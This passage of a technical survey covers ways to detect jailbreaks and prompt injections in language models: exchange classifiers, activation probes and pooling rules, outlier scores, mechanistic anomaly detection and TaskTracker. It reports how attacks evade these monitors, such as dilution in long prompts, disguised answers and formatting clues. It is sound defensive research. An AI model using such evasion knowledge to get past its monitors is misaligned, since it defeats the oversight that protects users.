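Almost all the added computation went into reading prompts. Both classifiers used models of the same size, and the average conversation had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so the input classifier read about 97% of the tokens.

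### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further testing by Cunningham and colleagues exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could spread a harmful request over a long, otherwise innocent context, so that the input classifier found no harmful passage. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt. Both tricks make the model's task harder and its answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack that combined the tricks, and to 49% under another. The gap between those two scores worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the quality of the answers less.

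Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the answer grows. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the prompt that set up the disguise. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes visible once the model starts to put them together. This required no new training because the existing input classifier worked well when it received the answer too.

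Hired testers attacked both systems with eight target questions:

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries by testers | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions in at least half the detail | 4 | 1 |
| Relative computing cost | 1 | 1.5 |

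The exchange classifier uses more compute because it reads answers with a larger model than the old output classifier did. Anthropic later removed most of the extra compute with a cascade.

Anthropic says that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. The observed rate did fall by that much, but the comparison is based on only 15 vulnerabilities. If both systems had been equally vulnerable per query, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters more than the model it guards. The better reason to prefer the exchange classifier is that it has information the old pair lacked in the places where attackers had got through. It also refused about half as much production traffic.

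### What the prompt alone can't settle

A classifier that reads only the prompt can't check whether the model would have refused anyway, or whether its answer would have contained anything dangerous. In *TRACE*, 57% of the prompts were harmful but only 45% of the answers were, even though half of the models that wrote the answers had been modified to remove their refusals. Blocking harmful prompts therefore causes some unnecessary interruptions. When Meta used Llama Guard 3 to check the prompts sent to Llama 3 in 2024, false refusals rose by 95%, compared with 25% when the classifier checked only the answers.

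Classifiers most often wrongly flag harmless questions about security and chemistry, partly because these share vocabulary with attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts that contained words typical of prompt injections. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one such word and 2.7% (three prompts) of those with three. More capable classifiers make fewer of these mistakes. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), no classifier with at least 4 billion parameters flagged any of the 125 harmless prompts, 50 of which contained security terms.

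Classifiers make similar errors on difficult chemistry. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a broad academic test and 26% of those in a graduate-level one. They also blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Sharma and colleagues found that, at the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on the two academic tests. They attribute the errors mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

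A more capable classifier will still raise some false alarms, though. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful requests in computer security closely resemble valuable defensive ones. A network's owner and an attacker can use the same words to ask how to test the same system for the same flaw. No classifier can tell two identical prompts apart, so the defender has to answer both, answer neither, or find out more about who is asking.

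## Training a probe on the model's activations

A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, and the simplest kind computes one weighted sum per token, which adds very little computation. The hard part is choosing which activations to use and how to combine thousands of token scores into one decision. A bad choice can make a probe miss nearly every attack.

### Building a simple probe

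Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes of about the simplest useful kind on four open models. The work has five steps:

1. Collect labelled examples. Tsatsos used XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which alarming words appear on both sides. One safe prompt, for example, asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.
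2. Run the model on each example and record the activations at one layer. Tsatsos averaged the vectors of the last eight tokens, which gave a single vector $x$ of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model.
3. Rescale each number to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training examples, so that none dominates just because its values are large.
4. Fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ of the formula below.
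5. Choose a threshold, preferably on harmless traffic like the service's own.

The probability of harm is

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sum $w\cdot x+b$ is the probe's score. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and large positive scores to probabilities near 1. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as for a text classifier, plus a penalty on large weights. A probe has thousands of weights, so with only a few hundred training examples, infinitely many choices of $w$ would separate the examples perfectly. The penalty favours small weights, which usually do better on new prompts.

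The amount of training data varies widely. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 examples. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

The labels determine what a probe learns. Most teams label requests or exchanges as harmful or harmless, but Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, labelled jailbreak attempts by whether they worked. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict success from the activations at the prompt's last token. On methods in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for two others, where guessing would give 50%. When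 the team left a method out of training, average accuracy on it was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. A probe that recognises the jailbreaks it was trained on may therefore be of little use against a new method.

### What a probe costs to run

For a probe that uses $L$ layers with $d$ numbers each, scoring a token takes one multiplication and one addition per number, or $2Ld$ operations. Cunningham and colleagues, in their work on Constitutional Classifiers++, give 46 layers and a width of 4,096 for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all its layers therefore needs

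$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate classifier needs about two operations per parameter, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion per token, or 21,000 times as many. If the layer count and the width were both twice as large, the ratio would still be more than 5,000.

A probe that takes little compute to run is only useful if it detects enough attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the recall of probes on a large Claude 3 model with that of classifiers built from smaller models of the same family, at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The better probes did about as well as a classifier that takes 2% as much compute to run as the model it guards.

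As a compromise, they also retrained a copy of the guarded model's last layer as a classifier that shares all the earlier layers with the original. This did about as well as a classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the model. The team put the compute overhead at roughly 4%, an illustrative figure because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The test data included 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked other Anthropic classifiers, but nobody had attacked these detectors directly.

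### Choosing the layer

The simplest way to choose a layer is to try them all. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The developer splits the training data into five parts and, for each layer, trains a probe on four parts and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been used for testing once. The developer then keeps the layer with the highest average accuracy. That average slightly overstates the probe's accuracy because the same data was used to choose the layer, so the final test needs new examples.

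Studies differ on which layers are best to probe. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and harmless prompts become reliably separable in early layers, whereas Kirch and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly with depth. Kramár and colleagues used a layer halfway through Gemini. Tsatsos found that the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 12 to 23, depending on which prompts were left out of training. Many layers probably carry about the same signal, so small differences in the data determine which one scores highest.

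### Choosing the token

The last token of the prompt is the natural place for a probe that has to classify the prompt before the model answers, but that token's vector may not carry enough information about the earlier tokens. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested last-token probes on three open models. The probes caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests. When Doda put the same kind of request inside published jailbreak templates, recall fell to 87% on Mistral, 72% on Llama and 64% on OLMo.

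The harmful request was still detectable in the activations. Software could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and in all 279 the same probe scored high at the request's own tokens and low at the end of the prompt. Doda also tried scoring every token and keeping the maximum, which caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt.

Modeling how the activations change over the course of a prompt worked better. Doda fitted one sequence model to plain harmful prompts and another to harmless ones, then checked which assigned a new prompt the higher probability. This caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the last-token probe flagged 23% to 36% of those. Doda offers the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

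Another approach is to append a short question asking whether the conversation is harmful, and apply the probe to the question's last token. The software can do this on a copy of the model's stored computation and then discard the copy, so the answer the user sees doesn't change. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested such additions on three open models, always with attacks from a dataset the probe had not trained on. The AUROC rose by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but only 0.6 on Qwen, where it was already close to the maximum.

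An instruction to sort the prompt into two meaningless classes, A and B, helped about as much as an instruction to sort it as malicious or benign. Classifying the prompt seems to matter more than the criterion, although naming the real classes raised recall at a 1% false positive rate.

### Short attacks in long prompts

A probe that scores every token needs a rule for combining the scores, which researchers call pooling. The obvious rule is to take the mean. Suppose a probe gives ordinary tokens a score of −2 and the tokens of a harmful passage +6, and the threshold is 0. A 30-token harmful passage in a 50-token prompt has a mean of

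$$\frac{30\times 6 - 20\times 2}{50} = 2.8,$$

which is a clear alarm. The same passage inside 100,000 tokens of program code has a mean of

$$\frac{30\times 6 - 99{,}970\times 2}{100{,}000} \approx -1.998,$$

which is practically the score of the code alone. The mean is above zero only if the passage makes up more than a quarter of the prompt, so 30 harmful tokens go unnoticed in any prompt of 120 tokens or more.

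Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness. If one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by accident, a 1,000-token prompt has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, but a million-token prompt is almost certain to cause one. Averaging within ten-token windows and keeping the highest average is a reasonable compromise. One stray token at +6 among nine at −2 gives a window score of −1.2, while a window inside the harmful passage still scores +6.

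An attention probe uses a weighted mean and learns the weights:

$$\frac{\sum_t e^{q\cdot y_t}\,(v\cdot y_t)}{\sum_t e^{q\cdot y_t}}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the activation at token $t$ after a small neural network has transformed it. The learned vector $v$ produces the token's score, and $q$ determines how much the token counts. Weighting the tokens this way delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each harmful token counts 150 times as much as an ordinary one, the 30-token passage has 82% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 4% in a 100,000-token one.

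Kramár and colleagues measured the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built very long prompts, of up to about a million tokens, by surrounding short requests with program code. The harmful requests, all about cyberattacks, stood at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Except where the table says otherwise, the probes had trained only on short prompts:

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
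|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest value of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes fail as expected from the arithmetic. According to the paper's text, attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but in its own results they raise none and miss most attacks. The running average in the second row gives the newest token half the weight, so in the example above a single stray token would lift it from −2 to +2. This may be why it flags so many harmless prompts. MultiMax has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score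 from each. With 20 heads, it missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 attacks, so the probe's 3.03% miss rate would be seven misses and the judge's 6.06% would be 14. With so few misses, the probe's lead over the judge could be chance, but the gap between either of them and the plain mean is too large to be chance. The probe handles long prompts well, but it missed many more attacks when a model had rewritten them as stories.

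The other way to handle long prompts is to train on them. The attention probe did well after such training, but the training cost 22 times as much. The main obstacle is memory. The small Gemma-3-4b model produces 2,560 numbers per token at each layer, so one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 5 gigabytes. Gemini's vectors are probably longer. The activations for the whole dataset did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team built special software to move them in and out.

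This is probably manageable for a company that trains one probe a year, but it is a bigger problem for a team that wants to try many designs. Kramár and colleagues, for example, had a language model write and improve about 2,500 designs. The best design from that search, trained only on short prompts, missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the long harmless prompts.

The comparison may be unfair to linear probes. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81 on a group of public datasets, while an earlier team's plain logistic regression had scored 0.94. They attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. With better settings, mean pooling would still do poorly on long prompts, but a well-trained linear probe with a suitable pooling rule might do better than the table suggests. In the 2025 Anthropic study, a linear probe with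 the running average performed well, while the same probe with a plain mean did worse than the smallest classifier tested.

### Scoring the answer while the model writes it

The Gemini probes and those in the 2025 Anthropic study read only the prompt. They can stop a request before the model writes anything, but like prompt-only text classifiers, they can miss attacks that are recognisable only in the answer. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that keeps scoring tokens as the model generates the answer.

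Training is difficult because the label describes the whole exchange, but the probe has to decide after every token. Suppose two exchanges start with the same 200 harmless tokens about cleaning products, and then one turns to making a poison gas and the other doesn't. The exchange about poison gas is labeled 1 and the other 0. Ordinary training compares the prediction at every token with the exchange's label, so the shared opening is labeled 1 in one example and 0 in the other. A prediction of 0.5 gives the lowest loss on the opening, although the opening is harmless and should score near 0.

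Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to training. One is to average the scores $z_t$ over the last $M=16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

If fifteen tokens in a sixteen-token window score −4 and one scores +8, the average is −3.25 and the probe does not flag the text. Averaging delays detection slightly. When a passage that scores +3 follows text that scores −4, the average takes ten tokens to rise above zero. Once the probe is in use, a running average replaces the window so that the software has to store only one number between tokens.

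The other change is to weight the loss towards the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

$$\sum_{t\ge M} w_t\,\big[-y\log\sigma(\bar z_t)-(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(\bar z_t))\big], \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'\ge M} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the team set it to 1. At that value, a position in a harmful exchange with an average score of −4 has about a thousandth of the weight of one with +3. Low scores on the harmless opening therefore add almost nothing to the loss, provided that the probe gives the harmful part a high score.

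In a harmless exchange, the same weights penalize false alarms. If one position scores +3 and 99 others score −4, the first carries 92% of the weight. This suits a system in which one false flag is enough to cut off an answer. The weighting also makes the averaging more important, because without it the largest weights could fall on isolated tokens with unusually high scores.

To test the changes, the team used about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe with neither change let the most attacks through. Each change helped by itself, and the two together worked best. Two alternative losses based on the highest score so far did worse. A 16-token window was about the best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

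The number of layers mattered too. The standard probe joins the activations of all layers into one long vector, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. Every version with fewer layers did worse. This is the best evidence so far against putting much effort into choosing a single layer, at least for a developer who can handle the data. Activations from all layers take up so much space that moving them to and from storage takes longer than recomputing them, so Cunningham and colleagues recompute them during training. Kramár and colleagues, who use one layer, recommend saving activations to disk.

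The full probe stopped more attacks than a text classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost as many as one built on Haiku 4.5. Anthropic now runs such a probe together with a text classifier. The 1.4% figure may be somewhat too low, because a flag at any point counted as a successful defence even if the model had already written something harmful. The attacks were also recorded in advance, so nobody had adapted them to the probe.

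### Comparing new inputs with stored ones

SALLIE, Azov and colleagues' detector, uses the activations at the last token of the prompt but fits no weights. It stores activations from about 65,000 labelled inputs, both text and images, and compares each new input with them. At each layer, it finds the $k$ stored vectors that point in the most similar direction and calculates what share of them came from attacks. It then averages these shares over a range of layers to get the final score. For text, the version for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 finds five vectors at each of the first 16 layers and raises an alarm if at least 52 of the 80 came from attacks.

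Azov and colleagues chose settings that kept false alarms to 0.1% or less on validation data. On the test data, the share of jailbreaks and prompt injections that each detector missed, and the share of harmless text it flagged, were:

| Detector | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 20% | 25% | 6% |
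| GPT-4.1 Mini, prompted as a judge | 7% | 1% | 0% |

A cheap commercial judge did much better than SALLIE on text, though SALLIE has the advantage of needing no separate model call. SALLIE did better on images. Its Phi-3.5 version caught all 646 image attacks but flagged 11% of harmless images, while the judge missed 33% of image jailbreaks and 23% of image injections.

The Gemma-3 version of the detector caught 99% of the image injections from one source and missed all 140 from another. An average over the two sources would have looked mediocre and hidden the complete failure on the second. Averaging activations over all tokens, instead of using only the last token, also made the detector flag more than 80% of harmless text.

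### Signs of a bad probe

False alarms on harmless technical questions are the easiest sign to spot. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, even when both were set to refuse the same share of WildChat conversations.

Tsatsos found a similar pattern with OR-Bench, a public set that includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. At the default threshold of 0, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of these prompts. To see how much the activations contributed, Tsatsos also trained a simple classifier on short sequences of letters in the prompt. Its AUROC on XSTest was 0.73, far below the probes' 0.88 to 0.93, but on OR-Bench it was 0.64, close to the weakest probe's 0.67. These probes therefore partly detect alarming language. The simple classifier takes minutes to train, and any developer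 who claims that a probe detects more than keywords should run one for comparison.

Large differences between training runs are another bad sign. A probe that contains a small neural network can end up with different weights depending on its random starting values, or seed. Kramár and colleagues trained every design with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. For one design, the weighted test error was 7.6% for the median seed, 4.5% for the chosen seed and 2.2% for the best. The linear probe with a plain mean hardly varied, at 6.4% for the median seed and 6.1% for the best. Improving the design helped more than choosing the seed. Replacing the plain-mean linear probe with the best design lowered the error by 3.9 percentage points, while choosing the seed typically lowered it by 0.3.

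Finally, a company that switches to an unrelated model has to train a new probe, because the activations mean something different. If the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, the old probe may still work. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one trained to follow instructions and one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probes' AUROC on XSTest never fell by more than 0.011, and in one case it rose by 0.027.

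Such a turn should weaken a probe only slightly. A probe measures only the part of an activation that lies along $w$, so after a turn of angle $\theta$ it should keep about $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two groups. For 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models kept more of the separation, between 88% and 98%.

A probe's threshold carries over to an updated model less well than its weights do. At the same threshold, the same probes flagged between 38% and 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the reasoning models, compared with between 29% and 42% on the base models. Azov and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied SALLIE's settings to Gemma 4, using stored examples from the new model. Adjusting only the threshold raised the F1 score from 0.62 to 0.79 for text and from 0.68 to 0.98 for images.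 After every model update, a defender should therefore reset the threshold on harmless traffic, measure recall again, and retrain the probe if recall has dropped.

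## Flagging unusual activations and unexpected shifts

The probes described in the previous section learn from examples of harm. Two other monitors work by comparison: an outlier score compares activations with those from ordinary traffic, and a shift detector compares them with the same model's activations earlier in the conversation. Outlier scores need no examples of attacks but raise many false alarms. Shift detectors suit prompt injection much better than jailbreaks.

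### Distance from ordinary traffic

The standard outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the mean and covariance of activations from ordinary prompts. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and that over ordinary prompts each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their correlation is 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together, the distance from the mean is

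$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{x^2-1.8\,xy+y^2}{0.19}}.$$

The point (2, 2) is 2.83 from the mean in plain distance, and (1, −1) is only 1.41 from it. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.05 and 4.47. Neither number in (1, −1) is unusual by itself, but the combination is very rare. If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 12% of ordinary prompts have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 2), and about one in 22,000 has a larger one than (1, −1).

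Real activations have thousands of numbers, which makes the covariance hard to estimate. A vector of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, far more than a few hundred prompts can determine, so developers simplify the estimate. The detector in *TrajGuard* (2026) keeps only the main directions of variation and regularises the covariance. It also measures the distance to a set of malicious examples, so it is partly a classifier. Developers can also ignore correlations, but then the point (1, −1) scores only 1.41 and looks ordinary.

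An autoencoder is a small neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. When trained only on ordinary inputs, it rebuilds those well and unusual ones badly, so its error can serve as an outlier score. In the two-number example, a linear autoencoder that compresses each pair to one number would learn the line $x=y$. It would rebuild (2, 2) exactly but turn (1, −1) into (0, 0). But it would also rebuild (10, 10) exactly, even though that point has a Mahalanobis distance of more than 10. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an autoencoder of this kind that takes one safety score per layer as input instead of the raw activations.

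### What outlier scores catch

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) builds an outlier detector from 200 harmless examples. The detector measures how the activations at the prompt's last token change from each layer to the next. It scores each change without using correlations, then combines the scores using a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between them. There are at most 48 scores, so 200 examples are enough to estimate these correlations.

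On four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the detector caught between 92% and 100% of jailbreaks that use a well-known role-play template, and between 65.5% and 99% of GCG suffixes. But it flagged between 13% and 22% of harmless prompts, although Min and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 10%. In a service with 10 million exchanges a day, even 13% would mean 1.3 million false alarms a day. A defender couldn't fix this with a stricter threshold, because 200 examples are far too few to set one for a 0.1% false alarm rate.

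The detector also caught every prompt injection that carried a written instruction, in both emails and questions about code, but it flagged 13% to 19% of clean inputs. The result probably overstates how well the detector works. In the published examples, each injection begins with a label announcing an instruction to the assistant, and the detector may be flagging that label. The team ruled out length as the explanation but did not test harmless text with the same label.

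A benchmark called MOOD gives results at a stricter false positive rate. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained their own guard models on data that deliberately left out seven kinds of failure. One kind was jailbreaks, and most of the others were misbehaviour by the model itself, such as extreme flattery. They then added an outlier score to the guard model's score:

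$$S_{\text{combined}}=S_{\text{guard}}+\lambda\,S_{\text{outlier}}.$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not lower recall on familiar kinds of harm. With a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, and thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations, the results were:

| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught | Average recall, seven kinds of failure | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
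| Guard model alone | 46.3% | 38.8% | 0% |
| With perplexity | 61.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 70.0% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance raised recall on jailbreaks by 9 to 22 percentage points for all six guard models tested, and it beat perplexity on five of them. Like other anomaly detectors, both scores flag unusual but harmless conversations as well as new attacks, but they respond to different kinds of novelty. A few odd tokens in a long conversation hardly affect its perplexity. The Mahalanobis distance depends on how the model represents the whole conversation, and in these tests almost any conversation in Swahili was far from the training data.

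New kinds of failure don't always look unusual in the activations. With the Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor caught only 1.8% of conversations in which the model wrote insecure code. The distance also helps less at lower false positive rates. Averaged over the seven kinds of failure, it raised recall by about 12 points at a 2% false positive rate but by only 1.2 points at 0.5%. Companies that aim for 0.1% may gain very little.

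This outlier score also depended on harmful examples, because it used the last-token activations of the guard model, which had learned from harmful conversations. When Feng and colleagues used activations from the original Gemma model instead, recall on jailbreaks was between 50% and 53%, not far above the guard model's own 46.3%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to need a model that already represents harm well. The guard model is separate from the model it protects, so a defender with only black-box access to that model can use this method too.

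### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag an output that the model produced in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI tested the idea on two models they had trained for the purpose. The models answered correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and used a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned from easy questions with the first group of names, then had to recognise when the models were using the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

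The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on Llama none exceeded 0.75 on any other task. Those other tasks included judging sentiment and comparing city populations, where Llama had clearly learned both ways of answering.

More elaborate features did not help consistently. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. One score based on these features counts those that never appeared in the trusted data. Its average AUROC on Llama was 0.737, against 0.741 for plain Mahalanobis distance, and the two scores succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks. The researchers also estimated how much each part of the model contributed to an answer, which is closer to the original idea. This worked slightly better than using activations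 on Mistral but worse on Llama. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* likewise reports no consistent gain over methods that use only activations, and its *mad research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging.

These experiments did not use crafted prompts or report recall at a fixed false positive rate, so they provide little direct evidence about jailbreaks. But they show that a model can switch to a different way of answering without its activations looking unusual.

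### TaskTracker: before and after reading

An outlier score can miss a prompt injection that is worded like an ordinary request, because only its source makes it an attack. A detector therefore has to take into account what the user asked for.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built such a detector, called TaskTracker, at Microsoft and the German research centre CISPA. It runs the model on the user's request $u$ alone and then on the request together with the outside material $m$, and subtracts the activations at the last token of each:

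$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)}(u+m)-h^{(\ell)}(u).$$

A linear probe then classifies the difference at one layer $\ell$. An instruction in the user's request affects both terms, so much of its effect should cancel, whereas an instruction in the email affects only the first term. TaskTracker wraps each input in a request that the model list the tasks it is about to carry out, which is meant to make the last token represent the current task. It reads the activations before the model writes anything. On Mistral 7B, the linear probe worked about as well without this wrapper, and omitting it lets the detector reuse activations the model computes anyway.

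TaskTracker was trained on about 418,000 clean examples and as many poisoned ones. Each paired a user's task, such as a question or a translation, with a paragraph from a public question-answering dataset. In the poisoned examples, the paragraph also contained a second, harmless task, such as a trivia question, at the start, in the middle or at the end. TaskTracker therefore learns from examples labelled by whether the outside text contains an instruction, but its training data contained no malicious instructions or jailbreaks.

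The test data did contain them, along with programming tasks and new paragraphs. With the best layer, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models, which had between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. Training on 5% of the data made almost no difference. Using Phi-3 14B, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared TaskTracker with Meta's Prompt Guard and with Prompt Shields, a commercial text classifier from Microsoft. They used both their own test data and a harder private set, with long documents, several languages and synthetic emails:

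| Detector | AUROC, main test | AUROC, private test |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker, retrained on data like the private set | not reported | 0.989 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |
| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |

Prompt Shields had been trained on data similar to the private set, and it beat TaskTracker there until TaskTracker was trained on similar data too. Such training therefore mattered more on this set than the choice between text and activations. The paper doesn't report recall at a fixed false positive rate, and even an AUROC of 0.996 doesn't guarantee good recall when that rate is 0.1%.

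The best evidence that TaskTracker detects more than a change of topic comes from a test in which clean and poisoned paragraphs contained the same questions. The poisoned paragraphs included an instruction to answer the question, while the clean ones worked the question naturally into the prose and followed it with its answer. Probes on early layers of Phi-3 3.8B did little better than guessing, but one on a later layer had an AUROC of 0.997.

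TaskTracker flags injections that the model ignores as well as those it obeys. A second version of the detector, which measures a learned distance between the two sets of activations, found similar distances in both cases. A defender therefore can't assume that an alarm means the attack succeeded. The team also tried two simple evasions, which failed, and entered TaskTracker in a public competition where attackers adapt to the defence.

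### Position and formatting as false clues

Many later injection detectors apply a probe to an agent's activations without subtracting a baseline. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows that such probes partly learn at what point in a conversation attacks occur. In the usual test data, the harmless examples come from other moments in attacked conversations. A classifier that used only positions and text lengths had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on applications it was trained on.

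They then tested six open models on harmless cases from the same moments as the attacks. At the default threshold, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of conversations with the injection removed. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection. Adding such cases to the training data and regularising the classifier more strongly cut these rates to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had worked on the agent, and 82% in applications absent from its training data. The same data also improved a text-only filter, so the gain did not require activations.

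*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for injections shown as images, but it could have been detecting the amount of text on the screen. For injections in a tool's output, catching 95% of attacks meant flagging 84% of harmless cases. The test had only 20 recorded sessions, so these figures are rough.

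Kale and Vishwanath point out that TaskTracker's comparison keeps the conversation fixed, which should remove position as a clue. Formatting and harmless instructions remain as clues. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had Mixtral summarise 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, which are full of instructions, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean paragraphs and 1.57 for poisoned ones. Firmly instructing the model to ignore any requests in the conversations reduced this to 0.54. Defenders can use such wording to reduce false alarms, but it won't help a user who wants the assistant to follow the steps in an attached manual. TaskTracker counts any instruction in outside material as drift, so it would probably flag the manual.

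### Choosing a baseline or labelled harm

A probe trained on labelled examples of harm is the better choice when the defender knows what to look for. Min and colleagues compared their outlier score with a supervised detector that also uses a model's internal signals. On plainly worded harmful requests to Llama-3-8B, the outlier score had an AUROC of 0.65 and the supervised detector 0.99. The supervised detector had trained on examples of the same kind, so the comparison mainly shows the value of labels. It also needed at least 65 runs of the model per prompt, which makes it slow in practice. Labels help less when the attacks come from a new source. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a probe trained on labelled data caught 59.5% of jailbreaks from datasets left out of its training, at a 3.7% false positive rate.

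Outlier scores are most useful where traffic is narrow and stable, such as questions to a bot about one company's invoices. Even there, it is better to respond to an alarm with a second check than with a refusal. Shift detection is preferable when untrusted material follows a trusted request. It helps much less against a jailbreak, because the user's own message is the attack and there is no trusted baseline. If someone else hosts the model and the defender can't access its activations, the defender could monitor the agent's actions instead. The detector in *DriftNet* (2026) does this using only the agent's logs.

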